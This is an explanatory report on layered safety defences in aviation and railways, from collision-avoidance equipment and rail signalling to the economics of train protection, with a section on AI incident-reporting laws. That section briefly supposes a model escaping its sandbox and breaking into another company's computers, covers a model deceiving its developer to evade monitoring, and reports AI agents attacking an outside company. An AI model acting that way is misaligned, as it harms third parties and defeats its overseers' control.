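The airliner also had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that normally follows its warning with an instruction to climb or descend. Its designers had switched off those instructions below 900 feet on descent, because normal traffic near an airport would trigger too many. The airline had trained its pilots not to manoeuvre on the warning alone. In simulation, a newer system that could give instructions down to 300 feet cut the risk of a near-collision by more than 90 per cent. The Army's own investigation, released in October 2026, found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management", according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026).

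Some of the airport's controllers knew about the danger years before the accident. After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or closing that part of the route. They made similar proposals in later years and got little response. They also asked the FAA to mark the risky areas on the helicopter chart as "hotspots". The FAA refused, partly because it used that word for hazards on the ground. From January 2018 to February 2025, radar recorded 348 occasions when a helicopter on this route or the one leading to it came within 500 feet of an airplane. Before the accident, the FAA had not used the radar data to track close encounters.

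The probable cause in the NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* therefore starts with the FAA, which had placed the helicopter route so close to the approach and had not acted on warnings. The investigation also found less familiar problems. The Army had not made its pilots aware of how far off a working altimeter could be, and the helicopter was at about 278 feet, above its 200-foot limit, when it struck the airliner. Its transponder was not broadcasting its position, although the crew had selected the setting that should have made it do so. These findings were useful, but the basic hazard had been in the FAA's own data for years.

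### Seventeen years of asking for ADS-B In

The NTSB first recommended a collision-avoidance system for all civil aircraft after a midair collision in Indiana killed 83 people in 1969. Getting such a system, TCAS, into service took about two decades and an act of Congress. In 2008 the NTSB urged the FAA to require ADS-B In as well. Two years later the FAA considered a requirement premature, according to Senator Cantwell's office. The NTSB raised the matter again in 2021, after a collision between two sightseeing aircraft at Ketchikan, Alaska, killed six people. In November 2024 the FAA replied that its existing rules were adequate and that it would not pursue more.

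The Washington collision happened less than three months later. By August 2025 the FAA's top air traffic official had assured the NTSB that the agency fully supported a mandate, according to *FAA Fully Backs ADS-B In Mandate, Senior Official Assures NTSB* (Broderick, 2025). The 67 deaths seem to have changed the FAA's position more than any new evidence about the equipment did.

ADS-B In is at least a broader remedy than a double hull. Since 2008, the NTSB has investigated 211 midair collisions and losses of separation, in which 281 people died. In almost half of these cases, it raised concerns about relying on pilots' eyesight. The FAA made a narrower fix much sooner. It restricted the airspace immediately after the collision and removed the stretch of route beside the airport from its charts six weeks later.

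But a receiver helps only if the pilots notice what it shows. The helicopter's crew had tablets, probably strapped to their thighs, that could display nearby traffic. Homendy thought the crew were unlikely to be looking at the tablets while flying low at night in night-vision goggles, and the tablets' alerts did not reach their helmets. The NTSB therefore wants an audible alert as well as a display. These systems also work best when every aircraft broadcasts its position, so exemptions for military flights weaken the layer for everyone else.

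The exemptions have been one of the main obstacles in Congress. The Senate's bill, the ROTOR Act, would require aircraft to have ADS-B In wherever they must already broadcast. It would also repeal a provision that lets military helicopters fly over Washington without broadcasting, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in December 2025. The Pentagon then endorsed it, but withdrew its support days before the House took it up in February 2026, citing cost and security.

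The House voted 264 to 133 for the bill, one vote short of the two-thirds that the fast-track procedure required. AVweb's *House Fails To Advance ROTOR Act* reports that one opponent, Representative Sam Graves, argued that the bill ignored most of the NTSB's findings and tied aviation to a single technology. His first point has some merit, since the NTSB made 50 recommendations and blamed the route before the equipment.

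The House had its own bill, the ALERT Act, which originally would have required only equipment "capable" of receiving ADS-B In. The NTSB pointed out that this was very different from having it in operation. After amendments, the NTSB accepted that the bill would address its recommendations, and in April the House passed it by 396 to 10. The victims' families still objected, arguing in CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision* that the bill relies on technology that is not ready to install, so operators would ask for waivers and Congress would face pressure to delay.

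House and Senate leaders had no text to show when they announced their agreement on civil aircraft in November, according to AviationPros' *Lawmakers Advance Aviation Safety Legislation, Amid FAA Funding Debacle*. Two days later, Senator Jerry Moran, who chairs the aviation subcommittee, said he would not be surprised if the bill failed to pass that year. *Congress’ ADS-B Mandate May Not Happen This Year, Senator Says* (Daleo, 2026) also reports that 47 of the 50 recommendations were still open.

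In early December 2026, the FAA still did not require ADS-B In, almost seven years after its rule on broadcasting took effect. The Army had put off resuming its training flights near the airport and hoped to restart them in January, according to AVweb. Congress had not passed a law twenty-two months after the Washington collision, whereas Parliament passed the 1889 Act within twelve weeks of Armagh.

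### Looking for the gap in advance

Near-miss reporting is the most direct alternative to waiting for an accident, though the main American scheme began after one. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles, outside Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn other airlines' pilots. In 1976 the FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots, controllers and others report mistakes in confidence. NASA runs it so that people do not have to report to their regulator, and the FAA normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly.

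Near misses are much more common than accidents, so they can show where an accident is likely. They cannot reveal a failure that has never come close to happening, voluntary reports miss many of them, and people get used to them. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) studied US airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines improved after accidents, including those of other airlines, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious harm. Something similar seems to have happened at Reagan National, where the alarming encounter in 2013 led controllers to propose a change, but hundreds of later encounters became routine.

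Engineers can analyse hazards before any accident has happened. Nancy Leveson developed a method for this called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), and the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes its four steps. The analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent and identify the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what information the controllers get back. For each action a controller can take, including giving instructions, they ask whether it would be dangerous to omit it, to do it at all, to do it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, they work out how each dangerous case could arise.

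An analyst applying the third step to Reagan National would ask when it is dangerous for a controller to approve visual separation. One answer is when the pilot is looking at the wrong aircraft. In the fourth step, the analyst would ask how the controller could fail to realise this, and the diagram would show that the controller has only the pilot's word for what the pilot can see. This can happen without any equipment breaking, so an analysis limited to broken parts would miss it.

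STPA produces an often long list of scenarios but doesn't estimate how likely each one is, so managers still have to decide which ones to pay to prevent. It also depends on the analysts knowing how people actually do the work. A team that relied on the rulebook, for example, would assume that pilots always spot the other aircraft before reporting that they have.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after fires and explosions on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator must explain what could go wrong and why its precautions are adequate, not just show that it followed the rules. This can expose missing evidence or a layer that everyone assumed somebody else was checking.

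People preparing a safety case can also end up defending a conclusion they already hold. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard, although the aircraft had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed the main dangers, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with such a long service record must be safe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) proposed using safety cases for advanced AI. A developer might argue, for example, that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, or that the controls around it would stop one. The Nimrod review suggests that somebody other than the developer should try to prove the argument wrong.

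### Incident reports for AI

Lawmakers have started to require AI developers to report incidents. The European Union's AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models and "high-risk" systems, such as those that help run critical infrastructure or select job applicants. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of the largest models.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | In force |
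|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay | Since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The same | 15 days at most, less for deaths and critical infrastructure | From December 2027 at the earliest |
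| California SB 53 | Injury or death from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or certain kinds of deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Largely the same as California's | 72 hours | From January 2027 |

Most of these triggers require actual harm, so the laws will produce reports of accidents more reliably than of near misses. If a model escaped from its sandbox and broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone, California's loss-of-control trigger would not apply. The developer might still have to report it under the provision on deception, which is the closest thing in the Californian law to a near-miss report. That provision covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke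 it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

California also exempts the reports from its public records law, and from 2027 its emergency services office will publish only an anonymised annual summary. Confidentiality encourages candid reporting, as it does in aviation. But NASA sends alerts when an aviation report reveals a hazard. An AI developer whose system has the same weakness as one a competitor reported might wait months for a summary that leaves out the technical details.

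None of the three laws creates an independent investigator like the NTSB. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models, but it also enforces the rules, so it may have to investigate an accident that its own supervision failed to prevent. After AI agents attacked an outside company in July 2026, the developer and two outside research groups published reports on the attack, but no public board was responsible for establishing the cause and recommending changes to the whole industry.

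## Are older layers kept when new ones are added?

Older layers are usually kept, at least for several decades. Engineers may do any of four things with an older layer, and railways have done all of them. They may stack the two layers, leaving the older one working alongside the new one. They may keep the older one as a fallback that takes over when the main layer is unavailable. They may absorb it by building its parts or its information into the new system, or they may replace it and take it away.

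### Signals, AWS and TPWS in Britain

Lineside signals rely on the block working and interlocking that Parliament required after Armagh, but the driver still has to see a red signal and brake early enough. A train at 125 miles an hour needs a mile and a quarter to stop, according to Rail Engineer's *Train protection and driver aids*, so a driver who misses the yellow caution signal cannot stop at the red.

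On 8 October 1952 a passenger train passed a caution signal and two red signals in fog, then hit a commuter train standing at Harrow and Wealdstone station, north-west of London. A third train ran into the wreckage, and 112 people died. Two months earlier, British Railways had finished the prototype of a device that could have prevented the collision. It combined the bell and horn that the Great Western Railway had used in the cab since 1906 with the track magnets of a rival system. The disaster made the existing project more urgent, and the government approved the device in 1956.

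The device became the Automatic Warning System (AWS). About 200 yards before a signal, the train passes over two magnets. The first, a permanent magnet, always starts a warning. The second, an electromagnet powered only when the signal is green, cancels the warning and rings a bell. At any other signal a horn sounds, and the brakes come on unless the driver presses a button within about two seconds. If the electromagnet loses power, the driver hears a needless horn at a green signal, which is much safer than hearing nothing at a red.

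The weakness of AWS is that the driver can cancel its warning with a button. The horn sounds the same for yellow and red, and a driver following another train may cancel it at signal after signal until the response becomes a habit. Once the driver has cancelled the warning, AWS will not stop the train, even if it then passes a red. *Read this edition's corporate memory, written by Greg Morse* credits AWS with a significant reduction in deaths from train accidents, but adds that it did not fully solve the problem of trains passing red signals.

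APM's *The Train Protection and Warning System* lists four fatal accidents of this kind between 1989 and 1999, at Purley, Cowden, Southall and Ladbroke Grove. The last two exposed different gaps. At Southall in 1997, staff had isolated the AWS on a high-speed train because of a fault. The train also had Automatic Train Protection (ATP), a more capable system on trial on that line, but it was switched off. The driver missed two caution signals and a red signal, and the train hit a freight train, killing seven people. At Ladbroke Grove in 1999, the AWS on a local train worked, but the driver cancelled the warning and passed a red signal. The train hit a high-speed train almost head-on, and 31 people died.

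British Rail developed the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) to address the weaknesses of AWS. According to Rail Engineer's *Issue 128* (2015), work began in 1988 and fitting finished in 2003. The regulations that made TPWS compulsory came out shortly before the Ladbroke Grove collision, too late to prevent it. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended installing TPWS across the network.

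TPWS uses pairs of radio loops between the rails. One pair sits at the signal and brakes any train that passes it at red. Another pair sits further back and acts as a speed trap. The first loop starts a timer on the train, and if the train reaches the second loop before the timer runs out, the brakes come on because it is going too fast to stop safely. The timer on a passenger train runs for just under a second, so with the loops 15 metres apart, the trap catches trains going faster than about 34 miles an hour. Freight trains take longer to stop, so their timers run longer and the same loops catch them at lower speeds. Engineers also install speed traps before some sharp drops in the speed limit and before the buffers at the end of a line.

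AWS is still needed alongside TPWS, which covers only selected signals, mostly those where a train that passes a red could hit another. TPWS also acts late, so the train may stop beyond the red signal, though normally before it reaches the point of danger. AWS warns the driver much earlier and at far more signals, including those showing caution. Most British trains in 2026 therefore run with three layers: the signal shows the driver what to do, AWS draws attention to it, and TPWS brakes if the driver still gets it wrong at one of the riskier places.

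### Taking the signals away

The European Train Control System (ETCS) checks the train's speed all the time, which neither AWS nor TPWS does. Beacons between the rails give the train its position, and in the version that Britain is installing, the control centre uses radio to send the train its distance and speed limits. An onboard computer keeps working out the last moment at which the train can brake in time. It warns the driver first, then applies the brakes if the driver doesn't.

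The driver reads the speed and distance from a screen, so the signals beside the track become unnecessary. In May 2025 Network Rail, which owns most of Britain's railway, removed the last of them from the Northern City Line, a 3.5-mile commuter route into the City of London. It was the second British line to lose its signals, after the Cambrian Line in Wales in 2011, according to Wilson's *History is made as First Commuter Railway in the UK goes Signal-Free* (2025). Almost 70,000 services ran on it in the following year, according to Network Rail's *Northern City Line celebrates one year of ‘no signals’* (2026).

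Even there, much of the older system survives. The trains still carry AWS and TPWS because they continue onto lines that use them. The interlocking still prevents the control centre from giving two trains conflicting routes. When Grant Shapps, then transport secretary, announced the money for the East Coast scheme, he explained that under ETCS in general, trackside sensors would stay to show where the trains are. The sensors and the interlocking used to control coloured lights, and now they supply information to a computer in the cab.

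On the busier East Coast Main Line, the signals have to stay for longer. Great Northern's commuter trains began using in-cab signalling between Welwyn and Hitchin in August 2026. Network Rail's *East Coast digital milestone signals a new era* (2026) calls that stretch an overlay, meaning a new protective system that works on top of an older one still in use. Trains without ETCS can still follow the signals while other operators convert their fleets one type at a time. Network Rail's *Grand Central fleet approval brings digitally-signalled high speed services closer* describes the approval of the first train of one such type. New signals are still going up elsewhere, including 116 that Network Rail switched on in a resignalling scheme in south-west London and Berkshire.

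### Positive Train Control

American railroads have mostly kept their signals and added computers that enforce them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) began asking for such a system after two commuter trains collided head-on at Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, killing four people. In 1990 it put the technology, by then called Positive Train Control (PTC), on its first list of most wanted safety improvements. Railroads tested several designs, but no general rule required them to install one.

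On 12 September 2008, a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. The commuter train's driver had been sending text messages on duty. The president signed the Rail Safety Improvement Act 34 days later. It required PTC on main lines that carry passengers or certain poisonous gases, and the Federal Railroad Administration later issued detailed rules (FRA 2010). The deadline was the end of 2015, but Congress extended it when most railroads were clearly going to miss it. The railroads finished installing PTC in December 2020, on about 57,500 miles of route.

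The rules specify what the system must do and leave the design to the railroads. FRA's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2014) lists four kinds of accident that PTC must prevent:

- collisions between trains
- derailments caused by excessive speed
- trains entering a work zone without permission
- trains running through a main-line switch (the American term for points) that is in the wrong position

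The big freight railroads chose the Interoperable Electronic Train Management System (I-ETMS). A computer in the locomotive stores a map of the track and uses GPS to find the train's position on it. Radios beside the line transmit what the signals show and how the switches are set, and the dispatcher's office sends temporary speed limits and other orders. The computer combines all this with the train's weight and length to calculate its braking distance. If the engineer ignores a warning, the computer stops the train. Between Washington and Boston, Amtrak uses a different system, which finds the train's position from transponders in the track.

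Both kinds work as overlays. The federal rules in eCFR's *Part 236* require different evidence depending on how much a new system relies on the old one.

| Type of system | What it does to the older method | What the railroad must show |
|---|---|---|
| Non-vital overlay | Leaves it in place | At least an 80 per cent cut in the risk from accidents that PTC is meant to prevent |
| Vital overlay | Leaves it in place, or protects newly built track | That the design follows the FRA's safety principles, including how the system behaves when parts fail |
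| Stand-alone | Replaces or substantially changes it, or protects track with no signals | With a high degree of confidence, that the system adds no new hazard without a remedy |

All three must also perform the required functions reliably. Signalling engineers call equipment "vital" if it is built so that a fault leaves it in a safe state. The usual example is a signal that turns red when its circuit loses power.

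A non-vital overlay can meet a looser standard because the railroad still relies mainly on the signals and operating rules beneath it to keep trains apart. If a railroad expects ten PTC-preventable accidents of similar severity over some long period, an overlay that reduces the number to two passes the 80 per cent test. A stand-alone system has no older layer to prevent the accidents it misses, so its safety plan has to cover the direct and indirect effects of every change in the railroad's operations.

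By August 2018 the FRA had conditionally approved nine full safety plans, according to its *PTC System Certification* (2018). Seven were for non-vital overlays, all using I-ETMS, two were for vital overlays, and none was for a stand-alone system. Even the overlay plans needed between 1,800 and 6,100 pages of appendices each, which may explain why few railroads would volunteer for the more demanding stand-alone category.

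### When the new layer fails

Under the federal rule, a train may continue if its locomotive's PTC computer stops working during a journey, but its top speed then depends on which older layers are still protecting it. The table shows the limits in eCFR's *§ 236.1029 PTC system use and failures*, as they stood in July 2026.

| Older layer still working | Passenger train | Freight train | Freight train carrying gases that are poisonous to inhale |
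|---|---|---|---|
| None (no block signals) | 40 mph | 40 mph | 30 mph |
| Block signals | 59 mph | 49 mph | 40 mph |
| Signals in the cab, with automatic train control | 79 mph | 79 mph | 79 mph |

When positive train control (PTC) fails, the crew must report it as soon as they safely can. If the fault is in the locomotive, the train may go no further than the next place designated for repairing or exchanging the equipment. On lines where the dispatcher can send orders to the train only through PTC, the train must move slowly, ready to stop for anything the engineer can see, until the dispatcher reserves the track ahead for it alone.

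These limits are stricter than those for the same signals on a line without PTC. A passenger train with block signals can run at up to 79 miles an hour on such a line, but a train whose PTC has failed must stay below 60. The lower limit accounts for the crew losing a protection they had relied on, and the resulting delay gives the railroad a reason to fix the fault quickly.

Older layers that depend on people need practice as well as maintenance. The same rules require dispatchers to train for PTC failures, with periodic exercises or simulations. If a railroad ever used PTC to drive trains fully automatically, its engineers would still have to start and stop trains by hand often enough to stay good at it. Ways to comply include four hours of manual driving or four hours in a simulator.

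### Santiago de Compostela

A fallback is dangerous if trains keep running as though the main layer were still there. On 24 July 2013 a Spanish express derailed on a curve at Angrois, near Santiago de Compostela. Railvolution's *Verdict reached on Angrois derailment* (2024) reports 79 dead and 143 injured. The train was travelling at about 180 kilometres an hour on a curve with a limit of 80. The sideways force in a curve increases with the square of the speed, so it was roughly five times what it would have been at the limit. The driver had been on the phone to the train's conductor and had lost track of where he was.

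Most of the high-speed line leading to the curve had ETCS, and engineers had tested it with this type of train in February 2012. Later that year the operator switched off the ETCS equipment on these trains, so only the older Spanish system, ASFA, was supervising the express on the day of the accident. ASFA could brake a train that passed a red signal, but it had no beacons to enforce the lower speed limit before the curve, so a train with green signals could approach at almost any speed. Rail Technology Magazine's *Analysing the root causes of Spain's high speed derailment* is therefore a little too broad in saying that the older technology at the site could not override the driver. Soon after the accident, the track authority, Adif, installed ASFA beacons there to enforce a gradual reduction in speed, so the older layer could have protected the curve all along if somebody had set it up to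 do so.

Investigators disagreed about how much the missing ETCS mattered. In 2015, a study for the judicial investigation named the lack of a working ETCS on the train as a major factor, Railway Technology reports. But the trackside ETCS ended a few kilometres before the curve, so switching on the train's equipment would not have been enough to enforce the speed limit at the curve. It might still have helped a distracted driver realise where he was, because ETCS alerts the driver when its supervision ends and prompts him to acknowledge the alert.

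The official inquiry is also in dispute. In 2016 the European Railway Agency questioned the independence and content of the Railway Accidents Investigation Commission's *Final Report on Serious Railway Accident No 0054/2013* (2014). In July 2024 a judge found both the driver and Adif's former head of operating safety to blame and sentenced each to 30 months in prison.

At Southall, too, a train kept running at full speed after losing an automatic layer, and safety then depended on one person's attention. The American rule for failed PTC would have slowed both trains. Switching off the older layer can be just as risky, as when Uber disabled a test car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving.

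### Flight engineers and radio beacons

In aviation, one older layer disappeared and another survived in reduced form. Many large airliners of the 1960s and 1970s carried a flight engineer, who sat behind the pilots and managed the engines, fuel, hydraulics and electrical power. Manufacturers then designed aircraft with computers that monitored these systems, showed the pilots any faults and made many of the routine adjustments.

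Pilots' unions in the United States objected that a third person also helped to look out for other aircraft and catch the pilots' mistakes. President Reagan appointed a task force to settle the argument. In 1981 it concluded that safety did not justify adding a third crew member to the new jets, and the Boeing 757 and 767 went into service with two pilots. But airlines kept engineers on their existing jets, whose controls needed a third person. A Boeing 727 normally flew with an engineer until its owner retired it. The layer disappeared over decades, as airlines replaced their aircraft.

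The FAA is keeping many of its older ground radio beacons as a backup to GPS. Aircraft use the signal from a beacon called a VOR to work out their direction from it, and for half a century pilots crossed the United States by flying from one VOR to the next. GPS is more accurate and works almost anywhere, so the FAA has been closing VORs, but it plans to keep about 590 of the original 900 or so. It wants any aircraft that loses GPS over the mainland to be able to reach an airport within 100 nautical miles and land there without GPS.

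Requiring a second GPS receiver in every aircraft would have given the FAA a much worse backup than VORs, because both receivers would depend on the same faint signals from space. A jammer can disable every GPS receiver for miles around, which is a common-cause failure with a β close to 1. A VOR is a worse navigation aid than GPS on an ordinary day, but it uses a much stronger signal, sent from the ground at a different frequency.

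### What decides the outcome

The table sorts the cases by what happened to the older layer. American signals appear twice because they work alongside PTC and also protect the train when PTC fails.

| Outcome | Cases | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked | Signals, AWS and TPWS on most British lines; American signals under PTC | Each layer catches something the others miss |
| Kept as fallback | American signals after a PTC failure; ASFA at Santiago; VOR beacons behind GPS | The newer layer can be unavailable while traffic is still moving |
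| Absorbed | The Great Western's bell and horn in AWS; interlocking and track sensors under ETCS | The new system reuses the design or needs the information |
| Replaced | Signals on the Cambrian and Northern City lines; the flight engineer | Every train on the line, or every aircraft of a new type, has the new system |

Mixed fleets are often the biggest obstacle to replacing an older layer. A railway can remove its signals only when every train that uses the line can run without them. This was manageable on the Northern City Line, where one operator runs one type of train. A main line also carries other companies' expresses, freight locomotives, maintenance machines and the occasional steam engine, and a single unconverted fleet can keep the signals in place. The flight engineer was easier to replace in this respect, because jets with two-pilot crews can use the same airspace as jets with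 three-person crews.

Certification rules also often make it easier to keep the old layer. In the United States, a railroad needs the FRA's approval to discontinue a signal system. If it asks as part of a change to its PTC plans, the agency must publish the request and invite comments. A railroad that keeps its signals avoids that step and can use the easier test for a PTC system that overlays them.

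Cost can be a reason to keep the older layer or to remove it. A railway that overlays a new system on its existing signals doesn't have to convert everything at once, but it has to maintain both systems. Signals are expensive to maintain, and staff have to work beside the track to do it, so the savings from removing them are part of the case for ETCS.

The hardest requirement may be to show that the line will be at least as safe without the old layer. This problem later arose with the ATP equipment that had been switched off at Southall. Network Rail planned to replace it with ETCS but needed a contingency plan in case ETCS was late. Smart (2015) compared ATP with an "enhanced" version of TPWS to help others decide whether the enhanced version could fill the gap. The comparison covered the individual lines out of Paddington, the signals between there and Ladbroke Grove, and the protection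 at the buffers. It had to be this specific because TPWS protects only the places where it is installed.

A fair comparison also has to include days when the new system is out of order. When a railroad asks to drop its signals, the FRA considers how trains would operate both with PTC working and with PTC failed. A new system can be better than the old one on almost every day and still leave the railroad worse off during a breakdown if there is no older system to fall back on.

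Older layers sometimes serve a second purpose. Many American railroad signals rely on track circuits, which run a small electric current through the rails. A train's wheels divert the current, which turns the signal behind the train red. A broken rail usually interrupts the current too, so the signal turns red before a train reaches the break. PTC can locate trains by GPS instead, but GPS cannot detect a broken rail. A railroad that removed its track circuits along with its signals would therefore lose some protection against derailment, even if PTC kept its trains apart. Federal rules require PTC to limit passenger trains to 59 miles an hour and freight trains to 49 where there is no broken-rail detection or equivalent safeguard.

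## How much do added layers save, and at what cost?

A railway that adds a new safety layer and keeps the old one has to pay for both, and the same money might save more lives elsewhere. Evans (2013) reports in *The economics of railway safety* that 89 per cent of the people killed on United States railways in the 2000s, excluding trespassers and suicides, died at level crossings. A computer that stops trains at red signals would have saved few of them. Economists therefore compare a layer's cost per death prevented with that of other ways of saving lives.

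### Putting a value on a small risk

The comparison needs a value of preventing a fatality, which is the sum a government is prepared to spend, on average, to prevent one death. Researchers usually get it by asking what people would pay to make a small risk slightly smaller. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to reduce their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one death on average, and that sum is the value. The official British figure for 2009 was £1.59 million. In the United States, the FRA used $6 million in 2010.

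Most of the cost of a new layer comes early, while the benefits are spread over decades. Analysts allow for this by discounting, or reducing future sums by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. If preventing a death is valued at $6 million, preventing one ten years from now counts as 6 ÷ 1.03¹⁰, or about $4.5 million today, at a rate of 3 per cent. At 7 per cent it counts as about $3 million, so a high rate makes most safety layers look less worthwhile. The usual justification for discounting is that money left unspent today could earn a return and buy more safety later.

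The result can be a benefit-cost ratio or a cost per death averted. The ratio is the value of everything the layer prevents divided by the layer's cost, so a ratio above 1 means the layer is worth having. The cost per death averted is the layer's cost, minus the value of any benefits other than preventing deaths, divided by the number of deaths prevented. A government can compare this figure directly with its official value of preventing a death.

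Many safety layers save lives at a cost well within what regulators normally accept. Stewart and Mueller's *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures* lists dozens of American regulations by cost per life saved, in 1995 dollars. Fire protection in aircraft cabins cost about $100,000 per life and emergency lighting along the cabin floor about $700,000. A ban on asbestos cost $132 million per life. Stewart and Mueller take $1 million to $10 million as the normal limit for American regulators.

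### The sums for Positive Train Control

PTC, which Congress required after the Chatsworth collision, was far from that limit. The FRA published its estimates, which cover twenty years, with the 2010 rule. The last two rows of the table are derived from the others.

| | At 3 per cent | At 7 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $13,206m | $9,548m |
| Deaths prevented | $269m | $176m |
| Injuries prevented | $204m | $133m |
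| Damage, delay and clean-up prevented | $201m | $131m |
| Total safety benefit | $674m | $440m |
| Benefit for each dollar of cost | 5.1 cents | 4.6 cents |
| Cost per death averted | about $285m | about $317m |

The last row is the net cost divided by the number of deaths prevented. In the 3 per cent column, the number of deaths is $269 million divided by $6 million, or about 45. The net cost is the cost minus the other benefits ($405 million), which leaves $12,801 million, or about $285 million for each death. The 45 is a discounted number, equal in value to 45 deaths prevented immediately. Working backwards from the two discount rates suggests that the FRA expected PTC to prevent roughly 60 deaths in all, or three a year.

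Under any reasonable cost estimate, the rule costs far more than its safety benefits are worth. The FRA's low-cost and high-cost assumptions gave totals of $9.3 billion and $22.5 billion at a 3 per cent discount rate, and even the lower total returns only 7 cents on the dollar. Almost two thirds of the main estimate is maintenance, which the railroads must pay for as long as they keep the system, much as an AI developer pays for computing power whenever a monitor checks a model's work. In 2012 the FRA relaxed some of the requirements. According to GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, the FRA expected this to save $818 million over twenty years at the same discount rate, which is more than the entire safety benefit of the original rule.

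Supporters of PTC had hoped it would pay for itself by making the railroads more efficient. Resor, Smith and Patel, in *Positive Train Control*, agreed that safety alone did not justify the expense. But they estimated that a system costing $2.3 billion to $4.4 billion to install would bring benefits of $2.2 billion to $3.8 billion a year. The FRA was more cautious. It thought pacing trains better could save 5 per cent of the big railroads' fuel, worth $175 million a year, and that more punctual freight trains could attract goods from the roads, where accidents are more common. With these gains, the benefits of PTC might equal its costs after 18 years at a 3 per cent discount rate, or 24 years at 7 per cent.

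The railroads called such benefits exaggerated, and most of the benefits depend on further equipment the mandate did not include. At least two large railroads had already tried and failed to build the precise dispatching system punctual freight would need. The FRA also warned that PTC's conservative braking calculations might reduce the number of trains a line could carry in the early years.

The FRA reported to Congress in 1994, and again in 2004, that the safety benefits were too small to justify a mandate. Yet Ellig, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, found no analysis of costs, benefits or alternatives in the hearings and committee reports on the 2008 Act. In a passage that Evans quotes, the FRA argued that Congress knew the monetary benefits were modest and had "in effect set its own value on PTC". If so, Congress would have had to value each death prevented at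 about $165 million, and raise the values for injuries in proportion, for the benefits to equal the costs. A legislature may choose to pay that much, but Congress left little sign that it had considered what else the money could buy.

### Britain's less ambitious system

Britain faced the same decision earlier and chose differently. In the late 1980s British Rail intended to fit Automatic Train Protection (ATP), which supervises a train's speed continuously, across its whole network. Two pilot projects showed that the equipment worked but was poor value. The safety regulator advised the government that other measures would probably save more lives for the money, and in March 1995 the transport minister decided not to go ahead. Evans (1996) reviewed the decision in *The economics of automatic train protection in Britain* and accepted that ATP would certainly save lives, but found that its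 costs far outweighed its benefits.

As a condition of the decision, the minister required the railways to develop a less comprehensive system, which became TPWS. Evans later compared both British systems with the American one.

| System | Cost | Safety benefit | Benefit-cost ratio | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATP, Britain (1994) | £482m | £57m | 0.12 | 8 per cent |
| TPWS, Britain (2002) | £550m | £99m | 0.18 | None |
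| PTC, United States | $13,205m | $674m | 0.05 | 3 per cent |

TPWS was supposed to be the cheaper system, and the table seems to contradict that. But the two estimates are eight years apart, and Evans thinks the ATP figure was too low. The different discount rates also make ATP look worse than it would in a like-for-like comparison. These problems don't change the main point, since neither system comes close to a ratio of 1.

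A minister told Parliament that the official assessment of TPWS valued each death at £2.65 million in 1997–98 prices, similar to the figure the industry used for accidents with several deaths (Hansard, 2002). Evans used £1.25 million. Raising his values for deaths and injuries to match would lift the ratio of benefits to costs for TPWS from 0.18 to about 0.3, so the costs would still be more than three times the benefits.

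British law also pushes companies to spend more on safety than a cost-benefit analysis would justify. In 1949 the Court of Appeal held that an employer could refuse a safety measure only if there was a "gross disproportion" between the sacrifice and the risk. Judges then had little except compensation payments to help them value a life. The widow of the miner in that case had received £984, equal to about £27,000 in 2009, when the official value of preventing a death was some 60 times higher. Evans argues that the extra margin made sense when the law undervalued lives but is no longer justified. The wording has stayed the same, though, and few managers want to test it in court after a fatal accident. Parliament settled the matter for TPWS by making the system compulsory.

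The decision to drop ATP looked much worse after the train crashes at Southall in 1997 and Ladbroke Grove in 1999, which killed 38 people in total. At the value per death used in 1994, preventing all 38 deaths would have been worth about £30 million. The analysis had allowed only £25 million, after discounting, for all the deaths and injuries ATP would prevent in twenty years, so the forecast may well have been too low. But £30 million is still only about a sixteenth of ATP's estimated cost.

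The value of a layer also depends on which layers are already there. Lord Cullen's inquiry after Ladbroke Grove had recommended a timetable for fuller train protection as well as TPWS. But TPWS was already going to prevent most of the same accidents, which raised the estimated cost of an accelerated scheme for the fuller system to £75 million per life saved. One argument against Cullen's timetable was that the disruption would drive passengers onto the roads and cause more deaths than the faster rollout prevented. Evans and a colleague later studied a similar effect, in which passengers switch to cars because fares rise to pay for train protection, and found that it would make little difference to total deaths.

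### Would the accidents have stopped anyway?

All these figures are forecasts. Checking them by comparing accident counts before and after a layer is added often makes the layer look more effective than it is.

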